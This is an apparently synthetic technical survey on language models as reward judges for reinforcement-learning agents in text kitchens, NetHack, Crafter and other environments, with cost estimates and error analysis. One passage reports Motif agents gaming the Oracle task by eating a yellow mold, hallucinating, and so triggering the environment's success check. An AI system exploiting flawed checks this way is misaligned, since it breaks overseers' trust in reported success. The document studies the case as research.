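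The agent starts by taking only random actions, then practises goals drawn at random from those it has discovered. ChatGPT proposes goals only after episode 4,000.

### What the judge reads

The judging prompt opens with the question of whether the player achieved each goal and, if so, when. Two worked examples follow, using excerpts of five and eight steps from a similar game. Together they cover ten goals, five achieved and five not, with a sentence or two of reasoning before each verdict. The prompt then gives the real trajectory and list of goals, with an instruction to think step by step. Colas and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for judging and 0.9 for the other two jobs.

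Several of the worked verdicts settle questions of interpretation:

| Goal in the example | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cook several ingredients | yes, step 54 | "Several" means at least two, and the player cooks the second one at step 54. |
| Move north, then move south | no | The player only moves north. |
| Cook a potato | no | The player slices the potato but doesn't cook it. |
| Cook an omelet | no | The game has no omelets. |
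| Achieved goal: do xx | no | The goal makes no sense. |

The last two are presumably there because ChatGPT also writes the goals and sometimes produces impossible or garbled ones.

The judge is therefore few-shot. Its examples show how to read a trajectory and what counts as finishing, whereas those in the negotiation experiments of Kwon and colleagues defined what the user meant by "versatile". Here the goal is given in words alone. Most of the goals appear in no example, so the judge evaluates them almost zero-shot. However, the examples come from the same kind of kitchen with the same commands, and a different environment would probably need new ones.

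The examples for the describing job contain mistakes. In one, the player cuts a potato at step 85, but the sample answer gives step 84. An agent that stored a sequence ending at step 84 would take the potato but stop before cutting it. In the judge's examples, the verdict for a similar goal gives the correct step, but the reasoning above it also puts the slicing at step 84.

Judging many goals in one call saves money but may reduce accuracy. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) asked models whether a complete record of events satisfied constraints on timing. Accuracy fell as the number of constraints in the prompt rose from 1 to 20 and as the relevant events lay further apart. Frontier models, however, handled long gaps well when the constraint was simple.

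### Goals that no single state can show

A judge that reads the whole trajectory can reward a goal such as bringing the onion to the counter "after you've opened and closed the dishwasher". A reward computed from the final state alone is the same whether or not the agent opened and closed the dishwasher first, because in both cases the onion ends up on the counter and the dishwasher is shut. Adding the last action doesn't help, because it is putting down the onion in both cases.

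Rewards that depend on earlier events are called non-Markovian. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes how to write them by hand, using a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far. For the onion goal, the automaton would move from "nothing yet" to "dishwasher opened" to "dishwasher closed again", and would give a reward only if the onion reached the counter in that last stage. Someone has to build an automaton for each goal, so the method doesn't help when the agent invents its own goals. The judge only has to find the events in the text and check their order. ELLM, an earlier agent whose goals also came from a language model, compared each goal with a caption of a single state, so it could reward only what one caption could describe.

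The agent also needs some memory, because a policy that sees only the current state has no record of whether it has already opened the dishwasher. LMA3 avoids this problem by replaying a stored sequence of actions in a fixed order.

### Nine errors in a hundred

To test the judge, Colas and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 100 trajectories. The judge missed about five of the 56 successes (9%) and wrongly answered "yes" for about four of the 44 failures (9%). With only 44 failures, the real rate of false positives could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The published check does not break down the errors by kind of goal. It also covers only success and failure, so it is unclear how often the judge misidentified the step at which the agent reached the goal.

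How much damage a 9% error rate does depends on how often the agent actually succeeds. If $p$ is the share of judged goals that it achieved, the share of "yes" answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{0.09\,(1-p)}{0.09\,(1-p) + 0.91\,p}$$

In the sample, where $p$ is 0.56, this comes to 7%. If the agent achieved only one goal in ten, it would be 47%. Ambitious new goals are riskier than the descriptions written after the episode, which are probably safer because ChatGPT has already picked them out as achieved.

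The learning rule also makes false positives persist. Suppose the agent has a correct eight-step sequence for slicing the yellow potato. In a later episode it picks up the knife and the potato within five steps, and ChatGPT wrongly describes this as slicing and confirms it. The five-step sequence replaces the correct one because it is shorter, and the agent then replays it whenever the goal is to slice that potato. As Colas and colleagues describe the rule, only a still shorter sequence can replace the wrong one.

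Another weakness is that the same model writes and checks the descriptions, so it may repeat its own mistakes. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) tested this on failed runs of web-browsing agents. Human raters judged 5.9% of the new descriptions invalid when there was no second check, 4.4% when the same model checked again, and 2.9% when a different model did. These rates represent only about ten, six and four invalid descriptions, so the differences could be due to chance, but the three methods ranked in the same order on a second set of tasks.

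### What the agents learned

The researchers wrote 69 test goals that LMA3 never saw. Nearly all consist of one verb and one object, such as "slice the red apple", and the hardest is to complete the recipe in the cookbook. A comparison agent trained on exactly these goals with hand-coded, error-free rewards. Most versions of LMA3 learned to reach a large fraction of the 69 on request. Colas and colleagues then used the hand-coded checks to search each agent's memory for sequences that achieved a test goal, with no further play:

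| Version (five runs each) | Test goals achieved after the search |
|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | 98% |
| Simpler example descriptions in the prompt | 99% |
| Simpler examples, no goal proposals from ChatGPT | 98% |
| Simpler examples, no step-by-step reasoning | 96% |
| Comparison agent with exact rewards | 100% |

The agents had therefore done almost everything on the list at some point, but had not always stored it under the right name. Colas and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT describing other things that happened in the same episode. Stored false positives would have a similar effect. None of the versions acted purely at random, so it is also hard to say how many one-verb goals an agent would reach by chance in 250,000 steps in the same small kitchen. The recipe is better evidence of learning, since the agent had to fetch two herbs and a knife, slice the parsley, prepare the meal and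 eat it. Two of the five full LMA3 runs completed it, as did three of the five runs with simpler examples.

The versions differed much more in the variety of goals they discovered. Elaborate examples in the describing prompt, such as "use the oven for the second time", led to a lasting increase in variety and more goals that combined several actions. Goal proposals from ChatGPT increased variety only a little, and nearly all of them were for some kind of meal. Removing step-by-step reasoning cut variety drastically, but the researchers removed it from all three prompts at once and ran no version without the judge, so the results don't show how much the judge depended on the reasoning or how much the judge itself contributed.

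The figure of 9,000 goals overstates the number of skills, because "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two. When Colas and colleagues tested how well the agents had mastered samples of these goals, they again used ChatGPT to determine what counted as success. An agent would therefore have scored well if it had learned behavior that ChatGPT wrongly counted as success.

### A budget of $240 a run

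ChatGPT cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a call used about 4,000 of them. With three calls per episode, a full run cost

$$10{,}000 \times 3 \times 4{,}000 \times \frac{\$0.002}{1{,}000} = \$240$$

All the experiments took 550,000 calls and about $4,400. The judge accounts for a third of the calls, or about $80 a run. Asking about each of 15 goals separately would have required up to 15 times as many judging calls, and asking after every step would have required 25 times as many. Running the game takes almost no compute. A full run has 250,000 steps, which would take a quarter of a second at the speed of *TextWorldExpress* (2022), a simulator that runs such games at a million steps per second.

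Colas and colleagues estimated that a neural network that could handle new situations would need about a million episodes, at roughly $22,400 a run, so they used a simple evolutionary algorithm instead. The agent varies its action sequences and keeps the shortest one that succeeds. This works because every episode starts in the same kitchen and each action always has the same effect. If someone moved the knife to another drawer, the stored sequences for slicing would fail. The researchers accepted this limitation because they were studying how an agent can generate goals, and they left generalisation to later work. For larger experiments, they suggested waiting for cheaper models or training small reward models to imitate ChatGPT's answers.

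Prices have since fallen. Ding relabelled and checked 3,000 failed runs for $2.98, or about 0.1 cents each, compared with 2.4 cents for an LMA3 episode. At that rate, a million episodes would cost around $1,000 if the trajectories were similar in length. Another way to save money is to have the language model write each goal as reward code, as in *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*.

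In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did train a neural network, over 10 million steps of Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world each time. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, described what the agent had achieved. The agent completed about 10 of the game's 22 standard instructions at least some of the time, while the comparison agents completed fewer than four. But the rewards came from comparing embeddings of the instruction and the latest step, so this method has the same dishwasher problem. Zhang and colleagues also warn that language models can write inaccurate descriptions of long trajectories.

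### Why the kitchen is all text

Colas and colleagues chose a text game so that they could study goals without having to solve vision and motor control. Text also made judging much easier. When the agent slices a pepper, the game prints "You slice the orange bell pepper", so ChatGPT doesn't have to determine from a picture whether the slicing happened. The researchers reported that in 2023, open-source models that accept images could not describe trajectories in an open-ended way, and even the best closed models needed extra training to detect success in a particular environment. Fine movements of a robot hand posed another problem because they are hard to describe in words.

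They expected the method to extend to worlds such as Minecraft, where another model would supply captions. Relabelling has since been used to train robots. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot policy that cannot yet perform a task trains on whatever other tasks its failed attempts accomplished.

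## NetHack: what it costs to judge billions of steps

A full LMA3 run in the kitchen took 250,000 steps. Agents that learn the dungeon game NetHack train for about two billion steps, 8,000 times as many. At that scale, the speed and price of the judge determine whether direct scoring is possible.

NetHack dates from 1987 and draws its world in text characters. The player explores a dungeon level by level, fights monsters, collects equipment and tries to bring back the Amulet of Yendor from the lowest level. The program generates a new dungeon for every game, so an agent can't replay stored action sequences as LMA3 did. Winning takes tens to hundreds of thousands of steps, and a player who dies has to start over.

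Researchers train agents on the game through the NetHack Learning Environment. In its Oracle task, the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level, and nothing for anything else. Two other tasks reward it only for reaching the third or the fourth level. When Zheng and colleagues trained agents on these rewards alone, the agents failed completely because the rewards were too sparse. The in-game score is a much denser reward, but it doesn't always reflect progress towards winning. For this reason, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language agents on NetHack, reports a separate measure of progress.

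A language model could reward useful events during an episode. It would have to judge individual moments, because one judgment per episode would be too infrequent and whole episodes were too long for the language models of 2023 to process. Individual moments are easy to describe in NetHack because the game prints a message on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens.", which can serve as a caption.

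### What one verdict costs

Suppose that the judge answers $N$ questions in a run, at $v$ questions a second. Each question has $k_{\text{in}}$ tokens of prompt and $k_{\text{out}}$ tokens of answer, and the provider charges $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token. Then

$$\text{cost} = N\,(k_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + k_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}), \qquad \text{time} = \frac{N}{v}$$

The $240 budget of an LMA3 run came from the same formula, with one price for both kinds of token.

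For NetHack, realistic speeds come from ONI, a system by Zheng and colleagues in which the judge works alongside the training. One A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, ran 480 copies of the game and trained the agent at about 30,000 steps a second. A second A100 ran the judge, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. Over the 19 to 20 hours of a run, it judged about 810,000 messages, or 11.5 a second. Judging all two billion steps at that speed would take

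$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}{11.5 \text{ per second}} \approx 174 \text{ million seconds} \approx 5.5 \text{ years}$$

The judge would need about 2,500 GPUs to keep up with the game. With one GPU, it could evaluate at most about 0.04% of the agent's observations.

The dollar cost depends on the length of the questions. ONI's prompt runs to about 350 words, and the model answers with a short account of NetHack, a one-sentence analysis and a label. A reasonable guess is 500 input tokens and 150 output tokens. Cloudflare's *llama-3.1-8b-instruct* page lists prices of $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.83 per million output tokens. Stronger judges cost more. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list gives $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 5 from September 2026, and Google Cloud charges $5.40 and $27 for Gemini 4 Neon.

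| Judge | One question | 810,000 questions | 2 billion questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Cloudflare) | $0.00026 | $214 | $529,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (AWS) | $0.00375 | $3,040 | $7.5 million |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google Cloud) | $0.00675 | $5,470 | $13.5 million |

These costs are for a single training run, and researchers usually repeat a run with five or ten random seeds. A model that reasons at length before it answers would cost more, since Google Cloud bills reasoning as output. Google Cloud also discounts cached input by 95%. Caching would help because the prompt barely changes from one question to the next, but even a full discount on the input would lower the Gemini bill by less than 40%.

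### Blank and repeated messages

These totals are upper bounds because they assume a new model query at every step. NetHack prints no message on 80% to 90% of screens, and one stored judgment can be reused for all of them. That leaves 200 to 400 million messages to judge. With Llama-3.1-8B, judging them would take between 7 and 13 months and cost roughly $53,000 to $106,000.

Most of those messages are repeats too. An agent sees the same sentence every time it kills a newt, for example. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues counted only about 70,000 different messages in a whole run, which the judge could process in under two hours for about $20. That agent failed to learn, however, so it probably saw less of the game than a successful one would. The cost depends much more on the number of distinct messages than on the number of steps, as in Chicken, where four stored verdicts were enough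 for 500 steps.

The saving depends on judging each message without its context. The judge gives "The door opens." the same verdict whether the door leads to unexplored rooms or to a room the agent has just left. This was good enough for general progress in the early game. But *MaestroMotif* (2024), which trains separate skills for NetHack, found that messages alone did not give the judge enough context to reward each skill differently.

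Reward code would avoid nearly all of the calls to the language model. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), for example, the model writes a reward function and revises it at most three times. But it is hard to write a program that recognises every kind of useful message in NetHack. Two other projects kept the language model as a judge of messages and trained a small network to imitate it.

### Motif: 500,000 comparisons before training

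Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, did all the judging before the agent started to learn. To get play to judge, they trained an ordinary agent on the in-game score for a billion steps, with ten random seeds, and saved 100 episodes after every 100 million steps. This gave them about 10 million observations, from which they drew 500,000 random pairs.

The judge was Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model. For each pair of messages, the researchers prompted it to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse both messages and answer "1", "2" or "None". The prompt's only description of the goal was one sentence favouring agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The researchers provided no labelled examples, so the judging was zero-shot. If a program could not find an answer in the model's output, they asked once more,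 and they dropped the pair if that also failed.

A small network then learned to imitate these preference labels. It reads one message $m$ and returns a number $r_\phi(m)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable values. As with human comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into $P_\phi(m_1 \succ m_2)$, the predicted chance that the judge prefers $m_1$ to $m_2$. Training minimises the average of the following loss over all pairs:

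$$\ell(\phi) = \begin{cases} -\log P_\phi(m_1 \succ m_2) & \text{if the judge chose } m_1 \\ -\log P_\phi(m_2 \succ m_1) & \text{if the judge chose } m_2 \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log P_\phi(m_1 \succ m_2) + \log P_\phi(m_2 \succ m_1)\big] & \text{if it chose neither} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the network gives "The door opens." a 2 and "It's solid stone." a 0. The predicted chance that the judge prefers the door is then 0.88. If the judge did prefer the door, the loss is 0.13. If it preferred the stone, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the two numbers towards each other and eventually past each other. If it chose neither, the loss is 1.13. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when both messages have the same number, so training moves the two numbers together.

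The agent doesn't receive $r_\phi$ directly. After rescaling, every value below the median $\epsilon$ becomes 0, which removes much of the noise from uncertain comparisons. What remains shrinks each time the message recurs within an episode:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m) / N(m)^3 & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared so far in the episode. The second "The door opens." earns an eighth of the first, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. Since $1 + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{27} + \dots$ is about 1.2, an agent that opened and closed a door forever would earn only about 20% more than for opening it once. The count therefore limits the damage from a false positive that the agent can repeat at will. When Klissarov and colleagues removed it, agents fell into endless loops around armour and weapons.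 The judge rated these items as useful, but the agents had no actions for picking them up or using them.

### What the comparisons bought

An agent trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher in-game score than one trained on the score itself, and a mixture of the two rewards did better still. Motif also made progress on the tasks of reaching the third and fourth levels, at which agents without it never succeeded. Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of this to the judge's tendency to reward events that usually lead to something good later. For example, opening a door earns no points in NetHack, but the agent has to do it to explore.

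The judge's verdicts also reflected human norms that aren't part of the score. The player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the score killed it 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's reward, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

The judge's verdicts were far from perfect. The message "It's a wall." reports no progress, yet it received one of the highest rewards, along with "You descend the stairs." and "You find a hidden door." In one published comparison, the judge preferred "There is a staircase up here" on the grounds that a staircase offers a way deeper into the dungeon, but this one leads up. The judge also tended to favour longer messages. The agents still learned well, perhaps because the reward only had to be right on average over many different events.

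On the task of reaching the third level, agents succeeded more often as the Llama 2 model used as the judge grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. The goal stated in the prompt also affected their behaviour. Compared with a prompt that stated no goal, one favouring gold led agents to collect 106% more of it, and one favouring combat led to 150% more kills. A prompt favouring descent had a much smaller effect, at 17%.

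On the Oracle task, Motif agents succeeded in about 30% of episodes, but they almost never left the first level. They had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, and if one of them looked like the Oracle, the environment counted the task as done. The false positive came from the environment's own reward, so a more accurate judge would not have prevented it. But agents trained on that reward alone never found the trick. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such anecdotes, notes that earlier algorithms had not found it either, and that the researchers guessed Motif's reward led to a deeper search of the game. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning produced agents that went down to the real Oracle. When Klissarov and colleagues stopped counting successes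 under hallucination, Motif still solved the task, but less often.

Motif has the language model judge 500,000 pairs however long the agent trains, and every run with the same goal can reuse the answers. If the answers were as long as the published ones, labelling the whole set would cost about $130 at Cloudflare's price for Llama-3.1-8B. Fewer pairs may be enough, since performance hardly changed when the researchers cut the set to about 100,000 and collapsed only at a few tens of thousands. The cuts removed the best or the most unusual episodes, so the collapse could be due to the missing variety as much as to the missing pairs.

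Motif's most demanding requirement is its data. Before it could produce a reward, another agent had to play for a billion steps, learning from the in-game score. People most need a language model as judge in environments with no usable reward, but there such an agent might never get beyond the first few rooms. Klissarov and colleagues point out that videos of human players could serve instead, where they exist. The learned reward model also stays fixed during training, so it has to extrapolate when the agent gets further than the recorded play did and meets messages that the language model never judged.

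### ONI: judging while the agent plays

Zheng and colleagues designed ONI to work without the recorded play. The agent starts training at once, and messages from its own play go into a queue for the language model to judge. The agent doesn't wait for the judgments, and the reward function improves as they arrive. Training kept 80% to 95% of the speed it had without the language model. The model judges the newest messages first, so most of its judgments are about things the agent has just started to do.

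ONI comes in three versions:

| Version | Question to the judge | Reward for a message it has not judged |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Is this message helpful? | 0 |
| Classifier | Is this message helpful? | 0 or 1, as predicted by a small network |
| Ranking model | Which of two messages is better? | a score from a small network, as in Motif |

The version with stored answers is direct scoring with a lookup table. The prompt contains four labelled messages (three helpful, one neutral), so the judge works few-shot. If $H$ is the table of verdicts so far, the agent's reward for message $m$ is

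$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} H(m) & \text{if } m \text{ is in the table} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

before division by the cube of the repeat count, which ONI takes over from Motif. The judge answers only yes or no, so a few coins and a hoard of several hundred earn the same.

Stored answers reproduce the judge's labels exactly, but they cover only messages it has already labelled. "You kill the gecko!" earns nothing until the judge has labelled that exact message, even if it has already rewarded killing newts, jackals and rats. The classifier can fill this gap because it learns from the spelling of the messages and will probably treat the gecko like the newt. It can also generalise wrongly, since a network that has learned to reward kills may reward a message about killing the player's kitten, which the judge would not. In ONI such a message still goes into the queue,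 so the judge may correct the mistake later, while in Motif the mistake remains.

After two billion steps, the classifier version matched Motif on the score and both level tasks, and fell somewhat short on the Oracle task. Zheng and colleagues kept the version of the Oracle task that hallucinating agents can cheat, so we can't tell from that result which method is better at finding the Oracle. Without any reward from the environment, the classifier version beat Motif on three of four measures of progress (experience level, dungeon depth, gold and number of places explored). ONI got these results without the billion steps of recorded play.

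The stored answers did almost as well as the classifier. Many useful messages, such as those about hidden passages and dead monsters, recur constantly in the early game, and these agents seldom got past it. The gap would probably widen in a game with more varied messages. The ranking model, which can score one event as much better than another, was not clearly better than yes-or-no answers.

### Eight thousand labels instead of 810,000

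Zheng and colleagues sped up ONI's judge by running it on four V100s, an older type of GPU, instead of one. The number of judged messages roughly doubled, but performance on the score and Oracle tasks stayed the same. This suggests that the judge's speed was not holding ONI back on these tasks and that many of the labels were redundant.

The researchers confirmed this by keeping only a random 10% of the labels, then a random 1%. At 1%, the version with stored answers did much worse, because most messages now earned no reward, while the classifier did about as well as before. One per cent of the 810,000 labels is about 8,000, which would cost around $2 at Cloudflare's price. The experiment shows that the classifier needed few of the judge's labels, at least for the beginning of the game. It did not realise the saving, because the judge still labelled everything before the system discarded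 most of the labels.

The judge did not have to be large either. Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference on the score and Oracle tasks. With Llama 2, the larger judge had been clearly better. By 2024, small models seem to have learned enough about NetHack to rate its most common messages. The test did not cover rarer situations, where more knowledge of the game might matter.

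The choice of messages sent to the judge can matter more than their number. In the ranking version, when the researchers kept only one copy of each distinct message in the pool from which they drew pairs, the agent failed to learn. The agent sees a blank message on most steps, but in a pool of 70,000 distinct messages the blank one appeared in hardly any pairs, so the network probably had too little data to learn its value. When the pool kept all the repeats, common messages appeared in proportion to their frequency, and the agent learned.

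### ELLM and the words without the model

ELLM, the earlier agent whose goals came from a language model, could not run on NetHack in its original form. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, had the model do something more demanding than grade events. At every step, it reads a caption of the current state and suggests what the agent might do next. A second, much smaller model, SentenceBERT, turns each suggestion $g_i$ and a caption $c_t$ of what the agent just did into embeddings $E$. The reward is the similarity to the closest suggestion, provided it exceeds a threshold $T$:

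$$r_t = \begin{cases} \max_i \cos\big(E(c_t), E(g_i)\big) & \text{if this exceeds } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the caption mentions a tree nearby, the model's list of goals may include chopping it down, and an agent that does so earns a reward close to 1. Each goal counts once per episode. In Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode with no reward from the game. Novelty-seeking agents unlocked fewer than three, and agents with exact rewards about nine. The goals generated by the model, OpenAI's Codex, never included making a wooden pickaxe, so ELLM agents could not earn a reward for it.

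In a second environment, where a robot tidies up misplaced objects in a house, Du and colleagues did store the answers. They asked GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) a yes-or-no question about each pair of object and place, such as whether a vase belongs in the kitchen sink, and reused the answer whenever the pair came up again. Depending on the room, the model rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones. Agents learned best in the two rooms where the model was most accurate.

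Storage helps less when the question describes the whole scene, as in Crafter, because scenes vary more than pairs do. Du and colleagues warned that regular calls to very large models could take too much time and money in some environments, and Crafter has since become one of them. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a rewritten version, Craftax-Classic, that runs 250 times as fast and makes training over a billion steps practical. One call per step would now take almost all the training time there too.

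For NetHack, Zheng and colleagues therefore built a stripped-down ELLM that makes no calls to a large model during training. A single sentence written in advance replaces the suggested goals. Even SentenceBERT was too slow. It cut training from 28,000 steps a second to 1,400, which would stretch a run of 20 hours to more than 16 days, and that was with stored embeddings. The researchers replaced it with a bag of words, in which the embedding of a text is simply the sum of fixed vectors for its words:

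$$E(\text{text}) = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$$

This substitute equalled or came close to Motif and ONI on the standard tasks, although it had no judge. Its success depended partly on the repeat count. Without it, the success rate was zero on all three tasks where the researchers tried this. Apparently, an agent can make good progress in early NetHack when it is simply rewarded for many different messages that share words with "killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". The good results of Motif and ONI on these tasks are therefore weaker evidence that the judge understands the game than they first appear.

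To find out what the substitute had lost, the researchers tried two opposite goals, one favouring gold and ruling out combat, the other favouring combat and ruling out gold. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold" have the same embedding and give any message the same reward. The actual goal sentences were longer and not quite as symmetrical, but the two agents still behaved almost identically, whereas ONI with stored answers produced one agent that concentrated on gold and another on fighting.

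For this test, the researchers relabelled the four examples in ONI's prompt to suit each goal. A goblin's death counted as helpful for combat and unhelpful for gold, while finding five gold pieces counted as the reverse. The prompt therefore gave the judge the right answers for the most common kinds of message. Motif's agents specialised in gold or combat even though its judge had no examples, so Motif is better evidence that a judge can work from the goal alone.

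*When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for simpler problems, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options. Numerical methods that used text embeddings generally matched or beat language models at a fraction of the cost. But in a simulated film-recommendation task, a language model did best when the reward depended on the content of a text.

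### Choosing which questions to ask

Some projects still call the model at every step, as *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does to produce part of the agent's reward. Most recent work instead tries to pick the questions whose answers will be most useful, which Zheng and colleagues had left for later.

*Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) states the general problem of choosing which states to label on a fixed budget. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) shows mathematically why it is not enough to choose the states where the learned reward model is least certain. For an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded play, uncertainty does the most harm in situations that a good policy is likely to reach, so the method combines uncertainty with an estimate of how reachable a situation is. In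 NetHack, that would mean labeling fewer strange messages from hopeless positions and more messages seen on the way down through the dungeon. The method needed fewer labels than its rivals across a variety of tasks, but like Motif, it requires existing recorded play.

Another option is to use a model that needs less compute than the judge to label the easy pairs. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), an embedding model first labels every pair. Its label is kept if it agrees closely with the current reward model, and if the two disagree, the pair may go to the judge. This equalled or beat PEBBLE, an earlier method, with 50% to 80% fewer labels from the judge. However, the embedding model and the reward model may agree on a wrong answer, as they well might about "do not kill monsters", and the pair then never reaches the judge.

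Two projects that do not train agents with a judge's rewards report larger or comparable savings:

- *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (2026) trains a cheap stand-in for a model that scores answers to mathematics questions. In the best reported case, this cut the number of calls by a factor of 19, including those needed to train the stand-in. It helped that many questions had several correct answers among the candidates, so the stand-in could afford to overlook some.
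- *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors* (2025) stores a language model's suggestions for which action to take. About 80% of requests found a usable stored answer, and the number of calls fell by a factor of about four. The tests included simulated robots, whose states almost never repeat exactly.

A method for choosing when to query a language model should outperform the same number of queries made without careful selection. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method for deciding when an agent should ask for advice against two baselines, one that spreads the same number of queries over random moments and one that uses them all at the start. ONI's experiments with more GPUs and with fewer labels varied only the number of labels, so they don't show how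 much a better choice of messages would have helped.

None of these savings would make it practical to judge every step. A 19-fold reduction would still only cut the judging time for a 20-hour run from 5.5 years to three and a half months. ONI's queue already cut the number of questions by a factor of about 2,500, and the classifier needed one verdict for every 250,000 steps with only 1% of the labels.

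## Web forms, Wordle, NetHack and a robot arm: direct scores compared with other uses of the model

Motif used comparisons and ONI mostly used yes-or-no verdicts, but both ran only in NetHack, so their results may not carry over to other tasks. In October 2024, Klissarov and colleagues published tests of all four ways of getting a reward from a pretrained model (direct scores, preferences, reward code and embeddings) in four very different environments. A 2025 version added tests with other judges. Preferences were the only method that worked in every environment. Direct scores did nearly as well on short web tasks but fell far behind on NetHack.

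### Four environments, two judges

| Environment | The agent's task | What the judge reads | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWob-Hard | five small web tasks, such as ticking checkboxes, counting shapes and playing tic-tac-toe | the page's HTML code | Llama 3 |
| Wordle | guess a hidden word from coloured clues, with 200 possible words | a description of the game in text | Llama 3 |
| NetHack | raise the in-game score | text from the game | Llama 3 |
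| MetaWorld | use a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, push a ball into a goal or sweep an object into a hole | camera images | PaliGemma |

PaliGemma is a small vision-language model with three billion parameters. In the main comparison, neither judge received further training, and the agents received no reward from the environment. Klissarov and colleagues ran every experiment with ten random seeds and took the learning algorithms' settings from earlier work without tuning them.

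For a direct score, the language model received one observation and gave a number from 0 to 5, with higher numbers for more progress towards the goal. For a preference, it received two observations and chose the one that showed more progress, or answered "None". A reward model then learned to reproduce these preferences, as in Motif.

The robot arm was an exception. Its published preference prompt has PaliGemma judge two images in turn on whether each satisfies the task, without having to choose the better one. The MetaWorld results are therefore weak evidence about side-by-side comparison.

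### What worked where

The main comparison appears only as a bar chart without exact values. On MiniWob-Hard, where episodes are short and vary little, direct scores did almost as well as preferences. They fell much further behind on harder, more open-ended tasks such as NetHack. Embeddings did worst overall, and reward code worked well only where a program had suitable variables to read.

Agents trained on preferences also did about as well as agents trained on rewards designed by people. Averaged over the four environments, they scored 89.9 out of 100, compared with 86.3. The 89.9 average benefited from a version of PaliGemma that the researchers had trained on images of the robot.

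In another test, GPT-4o chose the agent's actions itself, using worked examples and several rounds of self-criticism. It matched the preference-trained agents on MiniWob-Hard but did poorly in the other three environments, although it was a stronger model than either judge. With a million samples from the environment, a model trained on expert examples to choose actions reached a success rate of 87%, compared with 72% for an agent trained on preferences. The model needed about 350 times as much computation as the agent, even with the judge's computation included in the agent's total.

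Klissarov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in performance when they removed the judge's instruction to reason before stating a preference. Without the reasoning, ONI's estimated price per question would fall by nearly half, and the judge would answer faster because it would write far less text.

### Why comparing may be easier than scoring

The results show that preferences gave better rewards than direct scores on NetHack, but nobody in this study tested why. One plausible reason is that a judge has no fixed scale when it sees one state at a time. Suppose its score for a state $s$ is

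$$\text{score}(s) = q(s) + b$$

where $q(s)$ is how good the state is and $b$ is how generous the judge happens to be in that call. Opening a door might deserve a 2 and walking into a wall a 1. If $b$ is 0 for the door and 2 for the wall, the wall gets the higher score. When both states are in the same prompt, $b$ is more likely to be the same for both, and it cancels out:

$$\big(q(s_1) + b\big) - \big(q(s_2) + b\big) = q(s_1) - q(s_2)$$

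A scale from 0 to 5 may also be too coarse. Most events in NetHack are tiny steps towards winning, so a judge could reasonably score nearly all of them 0 or 1, even though it can still identify the better of two when comparing them directly.

Both explanations are conjecture, and a third possible explanation is how the answers were processed. The direct scores went to the agent unchanged, while the preferences were first used to train a small network. The network averages over many answers about similar observations, which cancels some of the random errors. The experiment therefore changed both what the model was asked and how its answers were used.

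ONI's ranking model was not clearly better than a classifier trained on yes-or-no verdicts, which suggests that how the language model's answers are processed matters. But the prompt for those verdicts included labelled examples, while the direct-score prompt had none. A cleaner test would train the same network on scores and on preferences from the same language model, with no examples in either prompt.

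### Recognising good states without predicting the next one

Klissarov and colleagues investigated whether GPT-4o chose poor actions because models don't understand how these environments respond to actions. They gave a model the current observation and an action, and asked which of two observations came next. They also gave it two consecutive observations and asked which of two actions had led from one to the other. The wrong option was sampled at random, and guessing between the two would be right half the time. Accuracy was relatively poor on both questions, but it was better on Wordle, so the researchers thought something else must also be limiting GPT-4o there.

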